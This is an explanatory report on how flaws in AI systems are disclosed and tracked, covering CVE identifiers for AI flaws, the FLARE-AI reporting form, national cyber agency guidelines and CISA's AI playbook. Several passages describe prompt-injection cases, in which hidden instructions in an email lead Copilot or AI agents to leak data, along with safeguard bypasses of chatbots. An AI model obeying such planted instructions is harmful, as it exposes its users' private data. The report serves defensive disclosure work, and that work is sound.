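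In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft assigned the identifier even though it had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

CVE records for flaws in AI systems seem to have been rare. In *State of AI Vulnerability 2025*, Fluency Security counted thirteen confirmed AI-related CVEs so far that year, three of which involved prompt injection. Such counts depend heavily on what the compiler regards as AI-related. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, separated attacks on AI itself from problems in the AI supply chain, which is a more useful way to count.

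In October 2025, the CVE programme's AI Working Group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook on which flaws in AI products should receive identifiers, and stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

**A safeguard bypass in a hosted model.** The ChatGPT-4o bypass that CERT/CC published in January 2025 is much harder to classify. The conversation exposes nobody's data. Under the CVE rules, getting past "inherently imperfect" detection should not normally count as a vulnerability, just as a malicious file that slips past antivirus software doesn't. Exceptions include a detection technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in how the technique is implemented. ChatGPT kept answering a message that it had already deleted, which looks like an implementation vulnerability and is probably the best argument for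 assigning a CVE identifier.

OpenAI would have the first chance to decide whether to assign an identifier. Its CVE assignment policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses and directs those reports to other channels (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers. The first exclusion depends on the kind of harm, so it probably doesn't break the rule against refusing a flaw merely because it involves AI.

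Even so, if someone published the same bypass today, the decision would pass from OpenAI to a Root. The two bypasses that CERT/CC published in April 2025 worked on eight and seven services respectively. Those companies presumably don't share the vulnerable code, so if a Root agreed to assign identifiers, the rules would favour a separate one for each service, making fifteen identifiers for two bypasses. A Root would more likely refuse.

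### AI companies as numbering authorities

OpenAI assigns identifiers mainly for software that it distributes, such as Atlas. Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on 28 July 2026 and can assign identifiers for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes (Callahan, 2026). Google and Microsoft have long been authorities for their own products. HiddenLayer, a security company that specialises in AI, became one in December 2023 (HiddenLayer, 2023).

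A company with this status gets the first say on flaws in its own products. This is normal for software makers but more awkward when people disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, a researcher who disagrees with OpenAI about whether a jailbreak is a flaw must still ask OpenAI first for a CVE identifier.

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the CISA branch that manages vulnerability coordination, told the VulnCon conference that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program. She was thinking largely of the ordinary software bugs that their models find. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies may assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in other people's products. Participants must have a person check each finding. They may not assign an identifier if the supplier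 is already a CNA, and must give any other supplier 72 hours to have someone else assign one.

This pilot doesn't cover flaws in the AI companies' models. A company could assign CVE identifiers to dozens of bugs in other people's code each week while its own policy doesn't allow them for jailbreaks.

Government Executive (2026) reported in August that Cerkovnik thinks the CVE programme may need leaders with AI expertise. She warned that narrow rules on who may serve on CVE boards could make that harder. Congress was then considering a proposal for the programme.

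### Money, volume and missing data

In April 2025 the programme "came close to shutting down altogether", according to *Computer Weekly*, because MITRE's government contract was about to expire. CISA extended it at the last moment. A year later Cerkovnik told the conference that contracts and funding were secure and that "Funding has never been an issue", though she declined to give specifics. Her second claim is hard to reconcile with the near-shutdown, which also showed that hundreds of authorities around the world depend on one American agency's budget.

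The CVE list had about 327,000 records by April 2026, including 48,171 from 2025. FIRST, an international association of response teams, forecast about 50,000 new records for 2026, while Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, expected 70,135. AI-assisted bug hunting has since increased the number of records. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 2,500 high- and critical-severity records from notable organisations in July, about five times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview in April.

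At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at the authorities of last resort, which handle flaws outside every other authority's scope. A flaw in a small AI product whose maker does not know about the programme would often end up in one of these queues.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added data only to records for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting, software that federal agencies use, and software that the government has designated critical. Most new records now lack severity scores, weakness types and product data from NIST, according to TJS Security Command Center's *NIST NVD Triage Shift Creates Structural Gap in Vulnerability Intelligence* (2026). A daily.dev summary of a *Dark Reading* article attributes the cutback to a 12% funding cut in 2024, the loss of skilled staff and a growing backlog. In May, the Commerce Department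 Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) gave NIST 60 days to produce an action plan.

The cut weakens one reason for wanting a CVE identifier for an AI flaw. A prompt injection flaw in a niche assistant can still get a number, but it may not get a severity score or a product name that a scanner can match unless the numbering authority supplies them.

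In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database, including whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an AI-driven environment (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). Comments closed on 13 October. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. NIST's question about severity scores concerns the same problem that Spring and colleagues met when they scored gradient descent.

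### One list or two?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models. In NVIDIA's view, an identifier should help users find and fix a particular weakness. Manipulated inputs and leaks of training data affect machine learning in general, so an identifier for one model would add nothing new. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query passed along by an application. The database is working as designed, and the application needs the fix. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the backdoor is in a specific file.

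This argument is mostly persuasive, but the database comparison makes the model look better than it is. A language model can't reliably separate commands from data, as a database can when programmers use it properly. MD5 also shows that an identifier can usefully cover a weakness shared by everything that uses an algorithm. However, people could replace MD5 with something better, while a company that wants a chatbot has no model to switch to that reliably separates commands from data.

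*How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, by the AI security consultancy StackAware, raises two weaker objections to a CISA suggestion to track flaws in AI models with something like the CVE system. The first is that CVEs already create a lot of noise, but an estimated several hundred extra records would barely show among 48,000. That estimate dates from before chatbots, however. The second is that AI systems don't behave the same way every time, but the rules call for reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, and an attack that works 30% of the time can supply that.

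The best argument for using the existing CVE list is that companies already organise staff, tools and patching deadlines around its identifiers. The security vendor Zafran argues that the lack of similar identifiers for AI problems delays fixes after discovery. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also favours bringing AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products and so have an interest in a longer list, but the argument from companies' existing use of CVE identifiers still holds.

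Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee want a separate scheme for AI flaws because reports about models have to meet statistical standards, and because many serious problems, such as bias, fall outside security. A hiring model that marks down women involves no attacker and violates no security policy. Expanding the CVE definition to cover such cases would make the list less useful to the people who patch servers.

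A sensible division would reserve CVE identifiers for cases with an attacker and a product that someone can repair or replace, such as library bugs, prompt injections that expose data, and poisoned model files that people have downloaded. Biased or unreliable behaviour would go to a separate scheme. Safeguard bypasses are harder to classify because they involve an attacker and a product, but any victim is a third party.

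Wherever bypasses are recorded, they need a common identifier so that eight companies and a researcher can tell whether they are discussing the same bypass. CERT/CC's note numbers already serve this purpose, but vulnerability scanners and federal patching rules don't use them.

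## FLARE-AI: one report form that sends AI flaws to several recipients

A researcher who finds a safeguard bypass that works on eight companies' chatbots has to report it to eight companies, whose forms differ. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their 1 July post launched FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source web form on which anyone can write one report and choose several recipients.

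FLARE-AI grew out of a larger proposal. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI passes reports on without such a centre. Because it is only a web form, CERT/CC or another recipient still has to pursue any company that ignores a report.

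### Twelve reporting systems compared

Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and three to CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, whose ATLAS project catalogues attacks on AI. Others belonged to public databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Two of the experts came from CERT/CC, one from CISA and one from MITRE. None came from a national response team outside the United States.

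| | CERT/CC | CISA | MITRE ATLAS | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports accepted | Vulnerabilities | Security incidents | All incidents | Any flaw or incident |
| Required fields | 13 | 18–20 | 15 | 6 |
| Total fields | 23–29 | 28–45 | 53 | 17–30 |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Process for sharing reports and coordinating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route to public disclosure | Yes | No | No | No |

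CISA's high figures are for its incident form. The survey left out other CISA forms, so these figures don't show how hard it is to report an unexploited flaw to the agency. Of the three forms surveyed, only CERT/CC's was meant for reporting such flaws.

Of the 12 systems, three accepted anonymous reports. Eight had a process for sharing reports with others, but that figure doesn't show whether they used it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

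Many of the AI researchers Zhu and her co-developers spoke to didn't know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew they could report flaws to CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Software security experts were better informed. The paper gives no figures, so this is an impression from conversations, though a plausible one. The developers think this lack of awareness helps explain why many jailbreaks end up on social media.

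Recipients also complained about missing information. To decide which reports to handle first, they need to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a field for it.

### What developers accept

Someone who finds a flaw would normally report it to the developer first, but some developers have no public way to receive reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from lists kept by the market analyst Gartner. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI issues in their policies. The study first appeared as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*.

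The results varied widely by type of company. Only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine-learning platforms. Someone who finds a flaw in a leading chatbot will therefore nearly always have somewhere to report it, but people who find flaws in a lesser-known company's platform often won't, and may need a coordinator to reach the right person.

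With the leading chatbots, the more common problem is that the company won't treat the flaw as a vulnerability. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. Ten of the fourteen that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, and every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of that. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a complete fix may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". The numbers are small, but the companies' reasons match the difficulties that CERT/CC and the CVE Program have had with models.

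A company may accept a report about a flaw even if its reward programme excludes that kind of flaw. Some companies, including Google, have a separate channel for abuse and content problems. But a finder may have to work out which channel applies, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls for more effective channels for outside researchers.

A lack of legal protection is another reason to report elsewhere. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, but only 18% of the others did. A finder who fears a lawsuit may prefer to report through CERT/CC, which accepts anonymous reports. But Piao and colleagues studied policies and didn't ask finders where they had sent their reports or why.

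### How the form works

A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

Answering yes to the last question blocks the ordinary report and shows guidance on which specialist authorities to contact. Possessing or submitting such evidence may itself be illegal. Only one of the 12 surveyed systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this kind of evidence.

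The other two answers sort the report into one of four types. A report is a security incident if an email agent has leaked contracts to a criminal, and a vulnerability if a tester has only shown that the agent could leak them. A hiring model that marks down women is a hazard if a company notices the problem during testing, and a real-world incident once the model has turned down applicants. Finders can report a flaw without first settling what "vulnerability" means, which helps because DeepSeek and CERT/CC couldn't agree on a definition.

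The six required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to be a name. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, results of repeated tests, and a session number that lets the developer look up its logs.

In the consultation, reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. The final design favours reporters, probably rightly, since a thin report is better than none. But such a report may be of little use to CERT/CC, whose own form requires more than twice as many fields. If the reporter leaves out both the steps to reproduce the flaw and an email address, CERT/CC can't reproduce it or ask about it. Success rates, which matter more for models than for ordinary software, are also optional.

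FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file in JSON, a labeled text format, so a recipient's software can read the report without anyone retyping it. A second version, JSON-LD, adds links, for example from a model's name to its developer's website. FLARE-AI can also convert a report to CERT/CC's format or fill in the fields a CVE record needs.

The labels also determine which recipients FLARE-AI suggests. It suggests the developer if the reporter names a model, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and the incident databases for harm that has already happened. These suggestions depend on reporters filling in the labels correctly. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about an attack that extracted internal details of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, but the report's system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo. OpenAI made all three models, so the report would still reach the right company. If the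 models had come from different companies, it could have gone to the wrong one.

### One report on its way to CERT/CC

Suppose the tester who used instructions hidden in an email to make an AI agent send out its user's private correspondence tries the same email on two rival agents. All three agents follow the instructions at least some of the time. She has used only test accounts, so she answers no to the question about harm, yes to the one about bad intent and no to the last one, which makes her report a vulnerability report.

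She selects the three products and describes the attack. In optional fields, she attaches the email and records that it worked in 12 of 20 attempts on the first agent, 9 of 20 on the second and 3 of 20 on the third. She says she plans to publish within 30 days. On the last page, FLARE-AI has already selected the three developers and CERT/CC as recipients. She can remove any of them, or download the file without sending it.

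FLARE-AI is still a demonstration and delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to take them, so she may have to send the file to some of the developers herself. FLARE-AI already passes reports to CERT/CC through VINCE. Greg Strom, a software engineer at the Software Engineering Institute, worked on that connection, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Staff from CERT/CC and the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team review the report. If they think it warrants disclosure, they arrange it with the developers and with companies that have built the agents into their own products.

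From here, CERT/CC handles the report much like any other case, and the optional fields become useful. The email worked on the third agent only 15% of the time, so a few failed attempts would not rule out the flaw. Based on the tester's figures, CERT/CC would need at least 19 attempts there for a 95% chance of at least one success. It also has to agree on a disclosure date with her, because its usual 45 days is longer than the 30 she chose. It can then issue CVE identifiers, after giving the developers the first chance to do so for their own products, and publish a vulnerability note.

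If all three developers receive the report on the same day as CERT/CC, they may start work before anyone has agreed on a common disclosure date, and one could announce the flaw before the other two have fixed their agents. When a flaw affects several products, the tester may do better to send her report to CERT/CC alone and let it approach the developers. But CERT/CC declines some valid reports, and if it declines hers, she will have to notify the developers herself.

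Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. It would send technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

### Does anyone act on the reports?

Neither study shows whether FLARE-AI produces more reports, quicker sorting or better coordination. Longpre and colleagues compared forms and asked experts about them. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws they had already found, which tested whether people could fill in the form. Their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. The FLARE-AI paper leaves the form's effects on reporting, sorting and coordination to future research.

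The study of company policies has the same limit. About 65% of the policies that mentioned AI gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of the others, but these figures don't show whether the companies responded. CERT/CC's notes on chatbots, despite their blank entries, are better evidence of how developers behave, because they record whom CERT/CC contacted and when.

There seem to be no public figures on FLARE-AI's use since July, and neither the launch post nor Carnegie Mellon's account gives any. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), a *WIRED* article, compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, which compiles users' reports of service outages. The comparison is a little generous because FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports. It therefore can't show the public which systems are attracting complaints, and its developers may not be able to count the reports either.

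Recipients such as CERT/CC could publish how many reports they receive through FLARE-AI each year, how many they accept and how many end with a fix that their staff have tested. Even small numbers would be a better guide to whether the form works than another survey of forms.

Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that schemes for reporting AI flaws have to handle large numbers of reports, many of them minor, and need credible organisations behind them. FLARE-AI could add to the volume, since it can send one trivial complaint to ten recipients. Security researchers warned during the consultation about near-identical reports with slightly different prompts. They suggested software that matches reports by meaning, because a search for exact duplicates would miss them.

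### A possible federal database

The credible organisation could be the US government. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June. The House science committee passed it that month in a package of AI bills (*Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*).

Ross's substitute text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, in consultation with CISA. NIST would also have to create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. The bill's definition of a flaw is almost identical to that of Longpre and colleagues, and requires neither malicious intent nor harm. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group consulted on the bill. A database using this definition could include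 the biased hiring model that doesn't belong on the CVE list, as well as safeguard bypasses.

It is less clear who would do the reporting. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, describes a programme through which developers disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The substitute text doesn't restrict reporting to developers, and outside finders would have more reason to use the database if NIST interpreted the text as letting them report.

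NIST has had to cut back its work on the National Vulnerability Database, so a second database might strain the agency further. The bill would allow a university or research institution to run the new one, so Carnegie Mellon could be a candidate. NIST would have to report to Congress within three years on what it had built and what its consultations had found, but it wouldn't have to count how many reports led to a fix.

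## Secure AI guidelines from national cyber agencies, 2023 to 2026

A shared form like FLARE-AI is useful only if the developer who receives the report is ready to handle it. Since 2023, national cyber agencies have been advising AI developers on how to prepare.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with CISA and other agencies in November 2023. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises organisations that run other companies' models. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned into a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The July 2026 guide from CISA and four partners covers disclosure programmes in general.

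| Document | Issuers | Audience | Main point on flaw reports | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, November 2023 | NCSC, CISA and 21 other bodies, from 18 countries in all | Providers of AI systems, including systems built on other companies' models | Consent for researchers to find and report vulnerabilities | Advice |
| Deployment guidance, April 2024 | NSA, CISA, FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Organisations running AI systems that someone else developed | Outside testing, and contract terms for data suppliers | Advice, enforceable only through a contract |
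| Code of Practice, January 2025 | DSIT | Mainly developers and operators of AI systems | A published disclosure policy | Voluntary code |
| European standard, December 2025 | ETSI | Same as the Code | Same wording as the Code | Voluntary standard |
| Disclosure guide, July 2026 | CISA, NSA and bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK | Software manufacturers and online service providers | A complete disclosure programme | Advice |

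### Consent for researchers and warnings for users

The 2023 guidelines advise AI providers to keep lines of communication open for feedback about security, and to give outside researchers consent to look for vulnerabilities and report them. They also advise providers to deal with problems quickly and, when needed, to publish bulletins in response to disclosures.

The agencies set no deadline for providers to reply to researchers and gave researchers no advice on what to do if a provider ignores them. They also wanted bulletins to include "detailed and complete common vulnerability enumeration". The phrase seems to combine the names of CVE, which assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities, and CWE, which lists types of weakness, so a provider could be unsure whether to supply an identifier, a weakness type or both.

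Their advice on risks that a provider can't remove is more useful for models. The provider should tell users further down the supply chain which risks they and their own users are accepting, and how to use the component securely. This is close to Lohn and Hoffman's earlier advice to warn users as well as developers. If a model company can't stop prompt injection, for example, it can at least warn a business that is about to give the model access to customers' email.

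Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CERT/CC's parent institute contributed to the guidelines. The leading developers therefore knew what the agencies wanted, but contributing didn't commit them to following the guidelines. CISA (2023) presented the guidelines as a complement to the voluntary commitments on AI safety and security that the US government was already promoting.

### Organisations that run someone else's model

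The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners is for organisations, such as banks, that install another company's model on their own servers. It doesn't apply to organisations that only use an AI service someone else runs. The agencies consider models to be software, which can have vulnerabilities like any other.

They advise the bank to ask the main developer for a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how. They also advise it to hire outside experts to test the system before using it, and to stay able to return to an earlier version if an update causes trouble.

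But the agencies don't tell the bank what to do if those experts find a flaw in the model itself. The bank could restrict its own system without telling the developer, leaving every other organisation that runs the model exposed. A sentence asking deployers to report such flaws to the developer, or to a coordinator if the developer doesn't respond, would have filled this gap.

The guidance comes closest to a reporting duty in its advice on third-party data. It suggests contract terms based on two of CISA's general security goals, which cover how suppliers report incidents and disclose vulnerabilities. These terms would be binding, but only the customer could enforce them.

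### The UK Code and the European standard

DSIT's Code has a more specific provision that developers and system operators "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". Including operators is sensible because someone who finds a prompt injection in a shop's chatbot may not know which company made the model. "Shall" marks a requirement of the Code, but the Code is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without penalty.

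According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, the consultation drew 123 responses, and 80% of respondents supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures are weak evidence of whether companies will comply, since the respondents chose to take part and could support a voluntary code without committing to follow it.

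Under the Code, a developer that can't resolve a threat must tell system operators, who must tell end-users. The warnings should describe the risk, its possible effects and what people can do about it. Developers also need contingency plans for cases where they can't supply an update.

An earlier draft of the Code required developers who couldn't supply an update to have ways of escalating the issue to the wider community, "particularly customers and other Developers". HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes, quotes this provision in its summary, *Cyber Security of AI*. The final Code doesn't require developers to warn one another. This is a loss, because the bypasses that CERT/CC published in April 2025 worked on the services of up to eight companies, and under the draft the first company to learn of one might have had to warn the others.

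The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains how four imaginary organisations could meet the policy requirement. The maker of a chatbot app could use an NCSC toolkit. A large-model platform and a company that detects fraud with machine learning could both follow ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure. A small organisation that releases an open model could publish a contact email address and promise to respond within 48 hours.

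The only organisation with a specific deadline is therefore likely to have the fewest staff, but forty-eight hours is still reasonable for an acknowledgement.

ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted them as a European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI kept the wording on disclosure policies and has a companion document on assessing conformance.

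Customers could push companies to follow the standard. In its guide, the UK government tells organisations to ask their model and cloud suppliers for evidence that they follow the Code. A large buyer could make this evidence a condition of purchase, but a small business has much less leverage over a company the size of Google. Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, expects the standard to influence regulators, audits and procurement even though it isn't a legal requirement. This is plausible, though he is policy counsel at HackerOne, which would profit from that influence.

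But a company can meet this requirement with a policy that excludes safeguard bypasses, such as jailbreaks, as long as the policy is clear and accessible. The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute have separately considered how disclosure methods might apply to bypasses. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they advise developers to establish mature security management and disclosure processes first, because developers without such processes may mishandle bypass reports.

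### The July 2026 disclosure guide

The July 2026 guide doesn't mention AI or models. Its listed contributors are CERT@VDE, CrowdStrike, Dragos, Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, and don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that hosts a chatbot could still apply most of the guide, but some of the advice is poorly suited to a model's behaviour.

CISA and its partners want companies to allow the widest possible range of security testing, because attackers ignore arbitrary limits. The same reasoning applies to safeguard bypasses. But their guide also lists activities that a company may prohibit, including social engineering and repeated access to a system. Researchers should exploit a flaw only as much as they need to confirm it.

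These limits are sensible for a server that holds customers' data, but a researcher testing a chatbot may need dozens of attempts to establish how often an attack works, and many bypasses resemble social engineering aimed at the model. An AI company that copied the list unchanged could prohibit the testing it needs. It would do better to allow a limited number of repeated attempts from the researcher's own test accounts.

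The agencies want companies to reply to researchers within two or three business days and then give them regular progress updates. They also recommend keeping vulnerability reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally reveal them. Companies should set time limits for fixing and publishing flaws, but the guide doesn't specify them, so a company could meet the only specific deadline, for the first reply, and still take a year to fix the flaw.

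The guide also recommends letting the researcher check the fix, which could take dozens of attempts for a safeguard bypass.

The guide includes sample safe harbour wording in which the company promises to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company also promises to make it known that it authorised the work if someone else sues the researcher. The agencies cite the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as examples of laws that worry researchers.

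The promise binds only the company that makes it. If a tester attacks an email assistant built on another company's model, the assistant's maker can authorise work on its own product but can't waive the model company's rights. The tester may need permission from both companies, and neither the guide nor the Code explains how to get it.

Companies should avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a developer corrects a vulnerability without mentioning it in the release notes. Developers of hosted models can easily make silent fixes because they can change a filter without asking customers to install anything. An AI company that followed this advice would publish a notice when it changed a model or filter in response to a report, with enough detail for businesses to decide whether to retest their products.

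The agencies also recommend assigning CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities that a company's own staff discover. Customers with an old version face the same danger whoever found the problem. Following this recommendation would make the CVE list more complete but also longer, especially as companies use AI to search their own code. It wouldn't settle whether a safeguard bypass should get an identifier, because the guide refers companies to the CVE rules on that question.

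The agencies make an exception for software that suppliers develop for governments, for which they recommend non-public disclosure. A flaw in an AI system built for a ministry might therefore never appear in a public record.

### A report that CISA missed

Two months before the guide appeared, Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, had trouble reporting a problem to CISA itself. GitGuardian scans public code for passwords and other secrets, and Valadon had found keys to CISA's Amazon cloud systems in a contractor's public repository. According to GitGuardian, the repository had been public for six months.

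This case involved leaked credentials rather than a flaw in an AI system or product, but it is a good test of the advice because the recipient was an expert on receiving reports. Nine notification emails went unanswered, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Valadon emailed the contractor and used CISA's disclosure platform, which the agency intended for vulnerabilities affecting the wider community. He finally went to a reporter, who passed the finding to CISA and whose site, Krebs on Security (2026), later quoted the agency's admission that it could do better.

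CISA responded immediately to the reporter's inquiry on Friday 15 May. It had the repository taken offline, revoked the contractor's access and replaced the credentials, though this took longer than it expected. Its staff also had to write a response plan during the incident because they had none for GitHub and cloud leaks. The logs showed no use of the leaked credentials outside CISA's own systems, and the agency found no exposure of customer or mission data.

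CISA explained that its reporting channels "were not well defined". The agency had a channel, but not an obvious one for reporting a problem with CISA itself. People who find AI flaws have similar trouble with companies that have separate channels for security and content problems. CISA says it is making its channels easier to use, and advises other organisations to publish reporting instructions in several prominent places.

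The failure is more embarrassing because CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires other federal agencies to be able to receive unsolicited reports before they publish a disclosure policy. Few companies have a stronger incentive than CISA to get this right, so a published policy is limited evidence that reports will reach the right person.

CISA published its account on 9 July, six days before the guide. Help Net Security suggests that the timing was deliberate, which may be true. It also describes the advice on customer support channels as CISA's own failure turned into a recommendation, which is doubtful. The guide cites a web page that its writers consulted on 10 December 2025, so they were already working on the guide five months before the incident.

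### Does voluntary advice change anything?

One objection to the guidelines is that companies can ignore them unnoticed because nobody is measuring compliance. Some evidence supports this. More than a year after the 2023 guidelines, a survey by Piao and colleagues still found that 36% of AI vendors had no public reporting channel. Woolslayer wrote in 2026 that many AI systems lacked basic ways to report flaws, though he gave no figures. Companies that provide models did much better in the survey, but some of them, including Google and Microsoft, had accepted vulnerability reports long before the guidelines. Without an earlier survey of the same companies, nobody can tell how much the guidelines contributed.

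The July guide recommends that companies count the reports they receive, assess the reports' quality, measure their own response times and give senior managers the results. But companies can keep these figures private, which would prevent researchers and customers from comparing them.

The agencies could reply that voluntary advice sometimes becomes law. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* describes this happening with smart devices such as internet-connected cameras. A European standard already required manufacturers to have a disclosure policy, and the UK government was preparing legislation to require a public point of contact. Parliament passed that law in 2022. The AI Code has also led to a European standard, though not so far to legislation. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose disclosure duties on many software makers whether or not they follow the Code.

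A published policy is also easy to check. Piao and colleagues could survey 264 companies because the policies were on the companies' websites. Publishing a policy commits a company to something specific, which researchers can cite when the company doesn't reply or threatens to sue.

This answers the objection for policies, but not for the handling of reports. The agencies could measure that too, by sending a sample of AI companies harmless test reports, including some about a model's behaviour, and publishing how long each company took to reply. They could test their own inboxes first. A test report about a leaked key might have shown CISA that its channels were confusing before Valadon found this out.

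## The US AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published on 14 January 2025, describes what a company should tell the government when it knows of an AI-related vulnerability or incident, and what the government may then do. Sharing this information is voluntary. The agencies' guidelines, by contrast, cover how an AI company should receive reports about its own products.

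Companies that share information this way get much of their legal protection from a 2015 law, which has lapsed twice and is due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

### The collaborative and its two exercises

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 to work with cloud providers, network operators, security firms and other government agencies on planning for and responding to attacks. CISA can't make members share anything, but those that do can compare what they see. For example, a cloud provider may notice strange traffic, and a security firm may recognise the malware behind it.

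In 2024 the collaborative held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imaginary incident. Microsoft hosted one in Virginia in June, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the other in San Francisco in September. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to see how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, where their plans and the government's fall short, and what information the two sides could usefully share. At the September exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the playbook.

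CISA released the scenarios so that other organisations can run the exercises. The agency describes their aims in some detail but not how participants performed, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the playbook respond to problems that arose during the exercises.

### What CISA wants to know

According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook is for AI providers, developers and adopters. A bank that uses another company's model can therefore share information under it, just as the company that trained the model can. The playbook goes further than the NSA's 2024 deployment guidance, which didn't tell a bank in that position to report a flaw in the model to anyone.

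CISA wants partners to share what they routinely learn before anything has gone wrong, such as suspicious activity around AI systems, attackers' methods, new vulnerabilities and ways of detecting attacks. A partner with a specific incident or vulnerability to report can use a checklist. Its main items are a description of the problem, how the partner noticed it, which AI systems and components it affects, who it has harmed, the technical evidence, and what the partner has done so far.

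The questions would suit almost any security report, but in an AI case the technical evidence should include the kind of detail collected through FLARE-AI, such as the results of repeated tests.

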